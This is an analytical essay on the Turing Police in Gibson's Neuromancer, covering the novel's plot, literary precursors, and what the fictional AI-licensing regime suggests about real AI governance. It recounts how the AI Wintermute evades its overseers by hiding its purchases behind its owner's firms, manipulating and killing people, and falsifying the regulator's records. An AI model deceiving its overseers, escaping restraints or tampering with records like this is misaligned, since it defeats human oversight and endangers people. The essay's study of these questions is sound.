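# The Turing Police in Neuromancer: a fictional regime of AI licensing and enforcement, and its use in debates on AI governance

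## The novel, and the bans on thinking machines that came before it

The Turing Police are fictional officers in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, a science-fiction novel about a computer break-in. They work for the Turing Registry, an international body that registers artificial intelligences (AIs), limits how intelligent they may become and destroys those that try to exceed that limit. Ace Science Fiction Books published the novel, Gibson's first, in July 1984. It is the only novel to have won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick Awards. Since the 1990s, people who write about AI law and policy have borrowed the name "Turing Police", mostly as shorthand for an agency that could inspect the most advanced systems and shut them down.

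### The plot

In Gibson's future, all the data in the world's computers appears as a shared landscape, which he calls cyberspace or the matrix. A skilled thief can plug his nervous system into it and break into company systems. Case was among the best of these thieves until he stole from his employers. They let him live but damaged his nerves with a Russian fungal toxin so he could never connect again. At twenty-four he is hustling in Chiba, Japan, and half trying to get himself killed, when Molly, a hired fighter with scalpel blades under her fingernails, collects him for an ex-soldier who calls himself Armitage. Armitage pays a clinic to repair the damage, but he also leaves slowly dissolving sacs of the same toxin in Case's blood, so the damage will return unless Case finishes the job Armitage has for him.

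Case and Molly want to know who is behind Armitage. Molly buys a name, Wintermute, from a street gang and takes it to the Finn, a dealer in stolen software. He identifies Wintermute as an AI in Berne with limited Swiss citizenship, and he has its Turing Registry numbers. Tessier-Ashpool S.A. owns its mainframe and its original software. Wintermute is acting on its own, though Case assumes the company must be giving the orders because nobody allows such machines any autonomy. The AI found a broken colonel, built the Armitage personality on top of him, and is using him to arrange a burglary against the company.

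Those owners are a family who run themselves as a corporation from Freeside, an orbital resort they own almost outright. They take turns in frozen sleep, and no shares in their company have traded on the open market for more than a century. One of the founders, Marie-France, planned two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Wintermute makes decisions and acts on the outside world, while Neuromancer has a personality and can run copies of dead people inside itself. Case comes to believe that Marie-France also built into Wintermute a compulsion to free itself and unite with its twin.

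Wintermute cannot do this alone. The hardwiring that holds it back is behind a lock. To open it, Case has to steer a Chinese military virus through the company's defences while somebody inside the family's villa makes Marie-France's daughter, 3Jane, speak a code word to a computer terminal in the shape of a jewelled head. The Turing Police arrest Case along the way, but the burglary succeeds and the two AIs merge. The new mind later appears to Case on a hotel wall screen and tells him that it is now the whole matrix. When Case asks what has changed, it answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It also says that it has found another of its kind, in old radio transmissions from the Centauri system.

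### Why the police carry Turing's name

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, helped break German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and later worked with one of the first electronic computers, at Manchester. In his best-known essay on machine intelligence, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game.

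In the first version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which by asking questions. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. These computers would have a storage capacity of around 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine.

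The game tests whether a machine's written conversation can pass for a person's, and it doesn't measure any ability above that. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The sample answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. To play well, a machine has to be slow at arithmetic and sometimes wrong, because people are. Turing also granted that the game may be weighted against the machine, which might think in a way quite unlike a person. Passing would therefore be much stronger evidence that a machine thinks than failing would be that it doesn't. The game would give almost no help to an official who wanted to know whether an AI was growing more intelligent.

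The name is better understood as a tribute to Turing than as a description of what the officers measure. In *William Gibson*, a study guide for university students, Brians (2016) gives roughly this explanation: Turing suggested that a computer might become indistinguishable from a human being, and the "Turing heat" (old gangster slang for the police) would keep computers from reaching improper levels of intelligence and power.

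A closer connection to the novel appears in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lesser-known talk that Turing (1951) wrote for a BBC radio discussion programme. In it he considered what would happen after machines matched people. He argued that machines would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. The Turing Registry exists to prevent very nearly what Turing described, machines making each other cleverer. It is doubtful that Gibson knew the talk. He later said he was almost perfectly ignorant of the technology he was writing about, and Turing's fame is enough to explain the choice of name.

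### Butler, Herbert and Asimov

The narrator of Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) comes across a country that has destroyed and outlawed advanced machinery. Owning a watch may be enough to bring him to trial for reintroducing machines, according to Sci Phi Journal. He finds the reasons for the law in an old Erewhonian treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which takes up three chapters of the novel.

The treatise argues that machines may have little consciousness now, but a mollusc does not have much either, and machines are developing far faster than animals and plants. They have advanced greatly in a thousand years, while animals and plants have hardly changed, and if the world lasts another twenty million years, machines could become almost anything. The treatise concludes that it would be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud" and forbid them any further progress. The Erewhonians then scrapped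 every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years, a cutoff they had reached by compromise, regardless of what each machine could do.

Boyle (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from a book on whether machines could be persons, reads Butler's chapters mainly as an allegory of the Victorian quarrel over evolution. Butler may have been mocking Darwin's theory, by showing that the same reasoning would give minds to steam engines, or mocking the people who wanted to suppress it. Boyle leaves the question open and suspects that Butler was either deliberately ambiguous or changed his position. On either reading, it would be a mistake to take Butler for an early campaigner against AI. His argument has still outlasted the satire, and its central step, that slow beginnings are no security when the rate of change is high, does not depend on it.

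Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes up the idea without the irony. In the novel's distant past, humanity rid itself of thinking machines in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. A commandment in the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture of Herbert's universe, still forbids building a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". The penalty for breaking it is death, and specially trained people do the calculating that computers once did. The commandment bans likeness to a human mind, which Turing's game would detect, and it applies to the first such machine anyone builds. Gibson's Registry, by contrast, allows machines that converse perfectly well but intervenes when they try to make themselves smarter.

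Isaac Asimov put the restraint inside the machine. In stories he began to publish around 1940, robots are industrial products, and their engineers fit them with a safety device, the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first or the second. These laws are part of the robot's brain and limit what it can do. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, points out that they are not laws in the legal sense, since no state backs them. He also reports the criticism that they place obligations on the technology and none on the people who create it, a point that matters for any comparison with Gibson.

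### What Gibson adds

Some of this survives in *Neuromancer*. Gibson's AIs have hard-wired shackles, which is Asimov's approach, but they also face the threat of destruction. Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025) quotes a passage from the novel in which a character warns Case that Turing will wipe any AI that starts working out how to make itself smarter. The organisation that does the wiping is new. It keeps numbered files, so even a dealer in stolen goods can find out which machine he is up against and who owns it. Treaties give it powers across borders, and its officers travel, ask questions and arrest people, including Case. This partly answers the complaint about Asimov, because people in Gibson's world are also answerable for helping an AI break its limits.

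An organisation like this makes sense only in a society that permits AIs. Erewhon has no advanced machines left to supervise, and in *Dune* all thinking machines are forbidden, so no one has to tell lawful ones from unlawful ones. Asimov's engineers hope that a well-made robot will not need policing. In *Neuromancer* companies own AIs and put them to work, so regulators have to let the useful ones run while watching each of them for signs that it is becoming more than a tool. This is much harder than enforcing a ban, and it has to continue for as long as the AIs are in use.

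Chesterman discusses David Collingridge's 1980 observation that society can easily control a new technology only in its early stages, when too little is known about the harm it will do to justify slowing it down. By the time the harm is plain, control has become slow and expensive. Butler's treatise accepts the first half of this dilemma and urges a ban on suspicion alone. Gibson's Registry is a response to the second half, since the machines are already in business, their owners are rich, and the authorities have to make do with supervision. As of May 2023, Chesterman found, no major jurisdiction had taken the Erewhonian course and banned research into general AI, either because the danger did not seem immediate or because a ban might drive the research elsewhere.

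### Six terms from AI governance

In policy proposals for real AI systems, *licensing* means that nobody may build, release or use an AI without first getting official permission. A *capability cap* is a legal limit on how capable an AI may be, whatever its owner intends to do with it. The Turing Registry enforces a cap, whereas a law against using AI to impersonate voters would restrict only how an AI is used.

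Capping a machine's intelligence requires a way to measure it, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Regulators have therefore turned to a *compute threshold*, which is a threshold set in law for the amount of computation used in training. Training is the process by which an AI model adjusts its internal numbers to fit large quantities of data. The computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Like the Erewhonians' 271 years, a compute threshold is easy to state and only loosely related to what a machine can do, though the relation is much closer than in their case.

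A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the category when better ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer has no practical way to recall those copies. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The same model can do much more in one harness than in another, so an inspector who tested the model alone could badly underestimate its abilities.

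## The rules of the Turing Registry as the novel gives them

Gibson never sets out the law that the Turing Registry enforces. In *Neuromancer* it comes up in scraps of conversation, most of them between chapters 5 and 14. The speakers are thieves, a fence, Wintermute, and three Turing agents who are trying to frighten a suspect. The fullest account comes from McCoy Pauley, a dead hacker whose skills and memories survive on a cartridge that Case plugs into his computer. Other thieves call him the Dixie Flatline because his brain activity went flat when he tried to break into an AI in Rio. He has first-hand experience of AIs, but he is not a lawyer, and at one important point he admits that he is guessing.

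Written out as a statute, their remarks come to nine provisions.

| Provision | Who states it | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| The Turing Registry lists AIs by number | The Finn | 5 |
| An AI may hold limited citizenship, while its owner keeps the mainframe and the original software | The Finn | 5 |
| An AI may not act autonomously | Case | 5 |
| No AI may be smarter than the Registry allows | Case | 7 |
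| Restraints in the hardware keep an AI from growing smarter | The Flatline, then Wintermute | 10, 14 |
| The Registry wipes any AI that starts working out how to make itself smarter | The Flatline | 10 |
| Every AI carries a device for destroying it | The Flatline | 10 |
| Conspiring to augment an AI is a crime | A Turing agent | 13 |
| Treaties let the Registry's agents act across borders | A Turing agent | 13 |

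The novel's nearest equivalent to a statute's statement of purpose is a speech in chapter 13 by Michele, one of the three agents. She tells Case that he has no care for his species, and that people have dreamed for thousands of years of pacts with demons, which have only now become possible. She objects to what Wintermute might become, and doesn't accuse it of having hurt anybody.

### What the Registry records

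The Finn has Wintermute's Registry numbers within minutes of hearing its name. The Flatline recalls that, before his accident, he came across a white cube in Rio's commercial sector with the densest ice (the novel's slang for software defences) he had ever seen. He withdrew and only had to tell his computer to look it up. It was an AI on the Turing Registry, and a French company owned its mainframe. If a thief can find this out with a routine query, the Registry must be open to the public or badly guarded. An entry seems to identify the AI and the location and owner of its mainframe.

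The Registry records equipment. In chapter 9 Wintermute tells Case that he has made a logical mistake by confusing the mainframe in Berne with the Wintermute entity. Wintermute describes itself as one part of a "potential entity", like a lobe cut out of a man's brain. The AI in Rio that nearly killed the Flatline belongs to the same family and is linked to Wintermute. Each machine could therefore be legal on its own, and the offence would be joining them. No character explains whether the Registry would count two linked AIs as one.

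### Citizenship and ownership

According to the Finn, Wintermute has "limited Swiss citizenship under their equivalent of the Act of '53". The Act is evidently another country's law, probably the Finn's own, and Switzerland has passed something similar. Gibson does not say which century the Act dates from or which legislature passed it. The Finn mentions it only as a model for the law that made Wintermute a citizen, and does not say whether it also set up the Turing Registry.

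The Finn calls the software that Tessier-Ashpool owns "original", and Case later calls it "basic". Neither word covers whatever Wintermute has learned or become since the company installed it. The Flatline finds the arrangement funny. He compares it to telling someone, "I own your brain and what you know, but your thoughts have Swiss citizenship", and wishes the AI luck (Ace edition, pp. 131–132).

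It isn't clear how much freedom this citizenship brings. Case says that AIs aren't allowed any autonomy, but the Flatline says they can work hard and buy themselves time to write cookbooks. An AI that buys its own time must have earnings, or something like them, and some choice about how to spend them. The two remarks are compatible if the ban covers acting in the outside world without the owner's authority, but not what an AI does in its spare time.

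A ban of that kind would be hard to apply, as Case discovers in chapter 10. He uses his computer to trace the ownership of the Frankfurt firm that supplied the Chinese virus for the burglary. The trail leads to a company in Berne and, after three more steps, to Tessier-Ashpool. Wintermute has been buying the tools for its escape through its owner's subsidiaries, so on paper the purchases are the company's. The Flatline says he can't see how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from one by the AI on its own.

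### The ceiling and the trigger

The novel gives two separate rules that commentators often merge. The first limits how intelligent an AI can be. In chapter 7, Molly asks Case how smart an AI is, and he replies that some aren't much smarter than dogs, while the smartest are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get". The second rule forbids an AI from trying to make itself smarter, however intelligent it already is. In chapter 10, the Flatline says that the nanosecond an AI "starts figuring out ways to make itself smarter, Turing'll wipe it".

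The two rules would treat some AIs differently. With only a ceiling, one of Case's dog-like AIs could improve itself a long way before it broke any rule, but with only a trigger, Turing would wipe it as soon as it tried. If a company built an AI far brighter than any before it, and that AI had no interest in changing, the ceiling would forbid it but the trigger would never apply. The rules also need different evidence, because an inspector enforcing the ceiling has to measure ability, whereas one enforcing the trigger has to catch an AI in a particular line of thought.

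Brians's study guide describes only the ceiling, but the ban on growth has better support in the novel. The agents charge Case with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence", and the charge mentions no level that the AI must not pass. Michele asks Case what his price would be for "aiding this thing to free itself and grow". The Flatline, a criminal hacker, also thinks that growth is the issue. The evidence for a fixed ceiling is mainly one sentence that Case says to Molly, and he then tells her that AIs have never been part of his line of work.

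The instant wipe has much weaker support than the ban. Only the Flatline mentions it, and he is exaggerating for effect (he says "the minute" and then corrects himself to "the nanosecond"). The agents expect to put Wintermute on trial, which would make no sense if it was certain to be wiped as soon as it thought of improving itself. By then it has been plotting for a long time. In chapter 15 Molly repeats Wintermute's story that, twenty years earlier, it saw somebody lose a key to the family's villa and got an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a drawer. It then killed the boy so that nobody else would find out.

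The Flatline's version could be literally true if only an AI that redesigns itself triggered the wipe. Wintermute would then have avoided this by hiring people to do the work, which would also explain why the law needs a separate offence for human accomplices. But exaggeration is the simpler explanation, because whoever wipes an AI has to notice the plot first.

The ceiling and the trigger may also be parts of one rule. Case talks about how smart the Registry will let AIs "get", which suggests that they can grow with permission. On this reading, an owner would apply for a certain level of intelligence, the Registry would approve it, and any growth beyond that level would be an offence. This is the neatest version of the regime and would amount to licensing in the modern sense, but it is mostly conjecture, since nobody in these chapters mentions an application, an approval or a lawful upgrade.

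### The shackles and the shotgun

In chapter 10 the Flatline guesses that Case's job is to cut "the hard-wired shackles that keep this baby from getting any smarter". In chapter 14 Wintermute, speaking to Case in the form of the Finn, explains that it can't speak the code word because it doesn't know the word, and wouldn't know it even if Case told it. "I am that which knoweth not the word," it says. The restraint limits what Wintermute can know, so it can't free itself by thinking harder and needs somebody else to learn the word and bring it to the right room.

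Case later calls this a manual override. Whoever built the shackles also built a way to open them and put it in the owners' house. It is never clear in these chapters whether the Registry required the shackles or the company added them for its own reasons. If the Registry did require them, it left the means of removing them with the party that had the most to gain from a cleverer machine.

The second safeguard is the electromagnetic "shotgun wired to its forehead" that the Flatline says every AI has carried since the first one. He doesn't explain how it works, but two other passages suggest what it would do. In the war story Case reads in chapter 6, Russian pulse guns wipe the circuitry of the light aircraft carrying Armitage's old unit, and the planes crash. In chapter 13, the Turing agents plan to erase the Flatline's cartridge with a pulse weapon. The shotgun is presumably a similar device,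 which would destroy whatever the machine holds with a burst of electromagnetic energy.

The shackles let an AI keep working for its owner, while the shotgun destroys it. The shackles need no supervision as long as they hold, but somebody or something has to decide when to fire the shotgun. The Flatline says that Turing does the wiping, but not whether it is done by an officer in the room, a signal from Geneva or a circuit inside the mainframe. The image of a gun at the AI's forehead also implies that there is one place where a shot would be fatal, but Wintermute has already told Case not to mistake the mainframe for the entity.

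### Whom the law binds

An AI that breaks the rules faces a trial and then, presumably, destruction. The agents tell Case that he will testify in Geneva at Wintermute's trial. They never name the sentence, but the Flatline's account leaves little doubt about it.

The agents arrest Case, a human accomplice, for conspiracy to augment, but the novel gives no penalty for this charge and doesn't say which court would try it. Michele offers him a choice of two destinations. In Switzerland he would be "merely a pawn in the trial of an artificial intelligence". In BAMA, the continuous city along the American east coast, prosecutors could convict him of ordinary crimes, namely data theft and causing a riot in which fourteen people died during his team's theft of the Flatline's cartridge. A moment later Michele drops the choice and tells Case to come to Geneva and testify or be killed on the spot,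 which is a worse penalty than any the agents mention for the crime itself.

The agents treat the owners most leniently. They have arrested a hired thief and say they have Armitage too, but they don't mention any charge against Tessier-Ashpool, which owns the machine and whose subsidiaries paid for the virus. Perhaps they regard the family as the victim of the plot. The only sign that owners can be liable involves Sense/Net, the media company that kept the Flatline's cartridge in its library. When Case says that Sense/Net will be angry to lose it, an agent replies that the company is already in difficulty "for having owned such a thing".

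This reply suggests that the Registry's authority covers more than AIs in the usual sense. The Flatline is a recording of a dead man. He calls himself a bunch of ROM (read-only memory), and he can't remember the previous minute unless Case connects him to a bank of working memory. The agents intend to erase him and don't mention a trial, although Wintermute, which is far more dangerous, will get one.

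The agents' own powers are vague. When Case asks whether they have any real jurisdiction on Freeside, and whether the resort's security force should be present, an agent named Roland says it doesn't matter. He explains that the treaties behind his arm of the Registry give the agents plenty of latitude, and adds that "we create flexibility, in situations where it is required". He is claiming a legal power while admitting that the agents go beyond it when they want to. They question Case at gunpoint with no local officer in the room, and nobody offers him a lawyer or shows him a warrant. Case assumes they are recording everything for use as evidence, so he evidently believes that some court will look at it.

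### A citizen under threat of destruction

Citizenship doesn't rule out execution, since many states have put their own citizens to death, but they have generally waited for a crime. In Gibson's world, the builders of an AI fit the gun before it has done anything, and on the Flatline's account, the AI can be killed just for thinking about how to make itself smarter. Human citizens are free to look for ways to become smarter, and most governments fund schools to help them. The Flatline explains this rule only a few lines after his joke about thoughts having Swiss citizenship.

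The citizenship can be read as a legal convenience. Companies are legal persons too. They can own property, sign contracts and be sued, mainly because this is useful to the people who deal with them, and nobody calls it a killing when a court dissolves one. Limited citizenship might similarly give an AI a nationality, a way to be paid and a court with authority over it, and the gun would then be a harsh form of dissolution.

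Alternatively, the Swiss may have recognised Wintermute as a mind with some claims of its own. In that case, the gun is a permanent death threat against a person, and the company's ownership of the hardware is close to slavery.

The first reading fits the novel better. Nobody appeals to Wintermute's rights, and in these chapters its citizenship could bring it only a trial, which would be at least as useful to the prosecutors. Michele calls it a thing and compares it to a demon. The Flatline keeps telling Case to say "it" instead of "he", though he grants that an AI, unlike himself, might write a poem. Still, the second reading can't be dismissed. If Wintermute were only equipment, the agents could destroy it as casually as they mean to destroy the cartridge, and they would have no reason to fly a witness to Geneva.

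Wintermute expects to end when it merges with its twin, so a trial after a successful escape would also lack its original defendant. "I don't exist, after that," it tells Case. "I cease." The court would have to decide whether the new mind inherited Wintermute's Swiss citizenship, Registry numbers and guilt.

### What Gibson leaves out

The largest omission from the rules is a way to measure intelligence, which an official would need to apply the ceiling Case describes. Case compares the weakest AIs to dogs, and the Flatline recognised the one in Rio by the density of its ice, but neither mentions a test, a unit or a score.

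The novel also doesn't explain how the Registry is funded. AIs are rare and expensive, so their owners could presumably afford a registration fee, but no character mentions fees, taxes or government contributions. Nor does anyone say who supervises the agents, and Case doesn't know where he could complain about them. Roland's phrase "our arm of the Registry" implies that there are other arms, and perhaps one of them supervises his.

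It is harder to tell how the rules apply to military AIs, which Case tells Molly are most of the bright ones. If the Registry's limit covers them, governments have let an international body decide how intelligent their weapons may be, and have allowed a gun inside each one. The Flatline's phrase "every AI ever built" implies that they have. Governments would be unlikely to all agree to this, and Gibson doesn't say how anyone persuaded them. An exemption for armed forces would be more plausible, but it would leave the Registry policing mostly the less capable AIs.

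It is unclear whether any state has stayed outside the treaties. Switzerland and BAMA both appear to cooperate, and Brazil has at least one registered AI on its soil. The Finn says that orbital law is much softer on genetic engineering, but Turing agents operate in orbit too. The best candidate for an outsider is Zion, a Rastafarian settlement in space whose founders Wintermute recruits to carry his team to Freeside. They tell Case in chapter 8 that they have no regard for outside law, though their tug is registered in Panama, according to a hotel switchboard.

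## How the Turing Police lose in the novel

Three Turing agents arrest Case at the end of chapter 12, and they are dead by the end of chapter 13. While they question him, they explain how they found him. Case and Molly learn most of the rest of the story inside the family's villa, from people who knew about the AIs long before the Registry became suspicious.

### From seven patents to a hotel room

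The trail begins at the Chiba clinic that repairs Case's nerves. Armitage pays the surgeons with a program that tells them how to do the operation, which Molly thinks will put them three years ahead of their competitors. The clinic's owner then applies for seven basic patents and gains a controlling interest in three major medical research consortiums. This is unusual for an illegal clinic, and it draws Turing's attention. Michele tells Case that the repair "may have been Wintermute's first mistake".

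The Registry was lucky that there were patents to notice, since there would have been none if Wintermute had paid the surgeons in cash, as Armitage pays the street gang that helps with the Sense/Net theft. Nothing the agents tell Case suggests that anyone in Berne had seen the AI misbehave. Their first evidence was the patents, a side effect in another industry. By the time it came, Molly had been working for Armitage for a couple of months, and some twenty years had passed since Wintermute got a boy to hide the key to the room with the jewelled head.

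From then on the agents followed people. They traced Case to the American east coast, lost him, and caught up as his team was leaving for Istanbul. Working backwards, they connected him with the riot at Sense/Net and asked the company for an inventory, which showed that the Flatline's cartridge was missing. Roland says Istanbul was easy for them because Molly had offended Armitage's contact in the secret police. On Freeside they apparently posed as tourists. The William Gibson Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, lists several earlier scenes in which Case notices three French tourists gliding over a river, eating breakfast and waiting for a boat to the casino. It says these may be the agents, but that this is unconfirmed. If they are, the agents watched the team for more than a day before acting.

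The agents' detective work is competent, but they have learned mostly about the people involved and very little about the planned burglary, which is due to start that day. Roland asks Case what he was supposed to do once he had broken through the defences, since "surely an operation of some kind is required". He seems not to know about the lock or the code word. None of the agents mentions 3Jane, who knows the word, or Peter Riviera, a performer who projects holograms from implants in his body. Wintermute recruited Riviera to charm 3Jane into opening the villa, and he is already inside. Molly has also gone, and the agents know her only by the false name in the hotel register.

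### Whose move was it?

Before the agents could charge an AI with plotting, they had to work out that an AI was behind the plot. The Flatline gives the novel's plainest statement of this problem in chapter 10, when he says he can't see how anyone would tell the company's moves from the AI's. Even Case, who knows the criminal world far better than most officials, first blamed the company.

Detectives often get past false paperwork by asking who stood to gain. The Flatline doubts that this would work with an AI, because it isn't human and "you can't get a handle on it". Case has just told him that Wintermute appears to be hiring thieves to attack its own defences, which looks like suicide unless the investigator already knows that it wants to become part of something else.

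Neuromancer, the twin AI, is a second suspect. It wants to stop the merger and has also been interfering with Case. In chapter 15 Case sees the face of his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee, on a corpse in the villa. He is certain that Wintermute has doctored the picture, even though Wintermute had warned him that "one burning bush looks pretty much like another". Several chapters later he realises that Neuromancer did it.

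The agents, however, correctly identify Wintermute. Michele names it before Case does, though she never explains how they made the connection. The difficulty of tracing the plot to an AI may have delayed Turing, but it can't be the reason the agents die. It might explain why they want Case alive. Company records would show only that Tessier-Ashpool bought a virus, while a member of the gang could testify about who gave the orders. Gibson doesn't say this, but it would give the agents a good reason to walk Case through a crowded resort rather than shoot him in his room.

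### Killed by the resort's machines

They take the lift to the hotel's roof meadow and cross it among people eating lunch. Michele keeps her pistol against Case's ribs, under a folded jacket. He glances up and sees one of Freeside's security drones banking against the artificial sky, a pilotless light aircraft whose painted wings make it look like a giant butterfly.

The party is crossing an iron footbridge when the aircraft hits them, and its propeller kills Pierre. Michele falls on her back and aims her pistol at the aircraft, but it smashes into the railing and sweeps her off the bridge. Roland chases Case into the trees, where a crab-shaped gardening robot drops from the branches onto Roland.

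The agents had chosen to work without the resort's security force, but they couldn't avoid its machines. Tessier-Ashpool owns almost all of Freeside, and the night before, Case had wondered whether a computer in the family's villa controlled the drones. Wintermute had evidently listened to the interrogation, because in chapter 14 it tells Case that "the French girl" called it a demon and accused him of selling out his species. Case's computer had warned him the evening before the interrogation that his hotel room was heavily monitored.

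Turing seems to have planned for a dangerous thief but not for Wintermute. The agents have a pulse weapon to use on the Flatline's cartridge, but Michele has only a pistol to defend herself with. They have also arrested Armitage, but he is free within hours. Case guesses that Wintermute killed Armitage's captors, though Armitage only stares when Case suggests it. *Neuromancer Part 4*, a set of teaching notes from George Mason University, draws the same conclusion as Case.

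Old-fashioned hardware hinders Wintermute much more than the three agents do. It can open the electronic locks on Freeside, but a mechanical lock isn't connected to a network, so it needs a person or a robot with a key. Molly says it complained that the Tessier-Ashpools' nineteenth-century furnishings were always getting in its way, and that it could have escaped long ago if the family had modernised as they meant to. One of these obstacles is the lock on the room with the jewelled head, which 3Jane calls one of her father's "Victorian awkwardnesses".

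### The people who remove the shackles

After the agents die, Case suggests giving up because Turing is now on to the team, but the Flatline quickly talks him into going ahead. Case also needs an antidote for the poison sacs in his blood, and only Wintermute's side has offered to deal with them. The agents had offered him a choice between testifying and dying. They knew how the clinic had repaired him but never mentioned the poison.

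Wintermute manipulates each of its helpers differently. It pays Molly and, she suspects, stokes her hatred of Riviera so that she will go in after him. It gave Armitage his identity, and when he breaks down and becomes Colonel Corto again, it ejects him into space in a lifeboat with the hatch open. The shackles in Wintermute's hardware don't restrain these people, so although it can't know the code word, it can find somebody who does and send others to get it out of her.

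Wintermute's helpers come closer to wrecking the plan than the police do. Molly breaks her leg in the villa. Riviera changes sides for the pleasure of it, smashes one of Molly's artificial eyes and urges 3Jane to keep the word to herself. Wintermute has to send Case in person, with Maelcum, the pilot from Zion. Neuromancer, another AI, comes nearest to stopping Wintermute when it traps Case's mind on a simulated beach with a copy of Linda Lee, leaving his body unconscious for about five minutes. Neuromancer later calls Linda its "last line of defense".

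3Jane hesitates to give up the word, partly because of the law. If she does, she tells Molly, "there would be Turing to contend with". Her fear of the Registry, like Case's, doesn't last. She gives up the word, three sung notes, with Molly's hands around her throat, while Case shouts that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but at least something will change.

Her family had intended something like this from the start. According to 3Jane, her mother Marie-France wanted the AIs to make the company's conscious decisions, with the family living on as parts of a larger, immortal being. Her father, Ashpool, couldn't accept this and strangled Marie-France. George Mason University's *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues* suggests that the Turing Police forbade the plan and had the two AIs cut off from each other. If so, this was an early success for the Registry, but 3Jane doesn't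 mention Turing. She says the family lost its direction when her mother died.

Ashpool also had better information than the police. He tells Molly that the company's computers woke him from frozen sleep twenty hours earlier and reported that "our intelligences are mad". He promised to deal with it, but then killed a cloned daughter and set about killing himself. There is no sign that he or the computers told Turing. A regulator would normally count on an AI's owner to notice trouble first and report it, but in this family one owner designed the breach, another apparently kept the warning to himself, and a third gave away the word.

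### Six hours without a wipe

The agents die while the hotel guests are at lunch. Case launches the Chinese virus at 2.32 p.m., and at 8.25 p.m. he and Molly are on their way to the room with the jewelled head. The Flatline expects Turing to arrive in force long before then, and bets that its hackers are already all over that part of the matrix. But when he checks from a nearby commercial system, neither the virus nor its operators show up, so any Turing hackers there can't see them.

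No second team arrives, and no one fires the "shotgun" that every AI is supposed to carry. This seems a good time to wipe Wintermute, since the Registry already had enough evidence to plan a trial and machines had just killed three of its officers. Gibson doesn't explain why it fails to act. Perhaps the news hadn't reached Geneva, or someone had to go to Berne and fire the shotgun by hand. Officials may also have doubted that destroying one mainframe would be enough, since the AI was linked to another in Rio. Or this may simply be a plot hole.

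The delay before the arrest is easier to understand, because Turing wanted to put Wintermute on trial and needed a living defendant and a witness. A fair procedure took time, and Wintermute used that time to kill the officers who were collecting the witness. An agency that wiped AIs on suspicion would have avoided this, but it would also have destroyed some innocent ones.

### What becomes of Turing afterwards

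When Case wakes after the merger, the jewelled head is reciting arrangements for money in Swiss accounts, passports, and "deep and basic changes to be effected in the memory of Turing". The new mind has altered the Registry's records and erased all evidence of the crime. No agent visits Case, who spends his share on a new pancreas, liver and computer and goes back to work as a thief.

The Registry still exists at the end of the novel, and its staff presumably remember that they lost at least three colleagues on Freeside, but they can no longer trust their own files. LitCharts' *Turing Police*, a study-guide entry, finds the organisation in only four chapters. No officers appear in the last two, where the organisation is present only as code names (chapter 21) and falsified records (chapter 24).

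The code names were already a poor guide to the AIs they labelled. In chapter 21 Case asks the second AI for its Turing code, which is Rio, and then objects that a code isn't a name. The AI tells him that its name is Neuromancer. It says that to call up a demon one must learn the demon's name, and that owners try to hide the true names of their programs. The Registry could tell an inquirer where this machine was and who owned it, but it apparently didn't know what the machine called itself, and there is no sign that it knew the machine's purpose.

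### Michele's case against Case

Michele is holding a gun when she talks about pacts with demons and asks Case his price. Her underlying objection is that Case has no right to make this bargain. He would collect the fee, while everyone else, who never agreed to the deal, would have to live with whatever he let loose.

The ending seems at first to contradict Michèle's comparison of dealing with AIs to making pacts with demons. LitCharts observes that the united AI pays everyone who helped it. It also removes Case's poison sacs, where a demon in a folk tale would have cheated him. When Case asks whether it is running the world now, it says that things aren't different, and it seems more interested in talking to its own kind than in ruling people.

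Michele said that Case would be bought, not that he would be cheated, and he was bought. Her worry was about everyone else, and the evidence about them is much less reassuring. Before the merger, Wintermute had murdered a child, three police officers and Corto, and by its own account it had given 3Jane hints that helped to drive Ashpool to suicide. It told Case that the parts of it that existed then would survive the merger. Case's only evidence that nothing has changed is the word of the new mind, which has just rewritten the police records and says that it is the whole matrix. Even the cure is unsettling, because it made his brain produce the necessary enzyme.

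It may not have kept all its promises, either. The Flatline asked to be erased as payment, and Neuromancer claims he got his wish "and more". On the last page, while working in the matrix, Case sees Linda Lee standing with a copy of himself and the boy whose form Neuromancer used. He also hears a laugh very like the Flatline's. Case never agreed to be copied, and the Flatline may still exist against his will. This falls well short of the catastrophe Michele feared, but it suggests a being that does what it likes with human minds.

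Case never answers Michele's argument. LitCharts' *Chapter 13* remarks that he understands the implications of freeing the AI but isn't afraid of this particular technology. He later pleads with 3Jane that any change would be better than none, and a few minutes afterwards he flies the virus into the last defences with what Gibson calls a "wish to die". A man in that state is a poor choice to take risks on behalf of humanity, so Michele is right about him in this respect.

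### Justified guards or frightened humans

TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, sides with the agents. It lists both AIs under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot" and says the Registry exists because AIs are unreliable. The killings support this reading, and so does the AI Neuromancer's own talk of demons, which repeats Michele's comparison almost word for word. Gibson is unlikely to have meant the image only as a sign of police hysteria, since he also gave it to the suspect.

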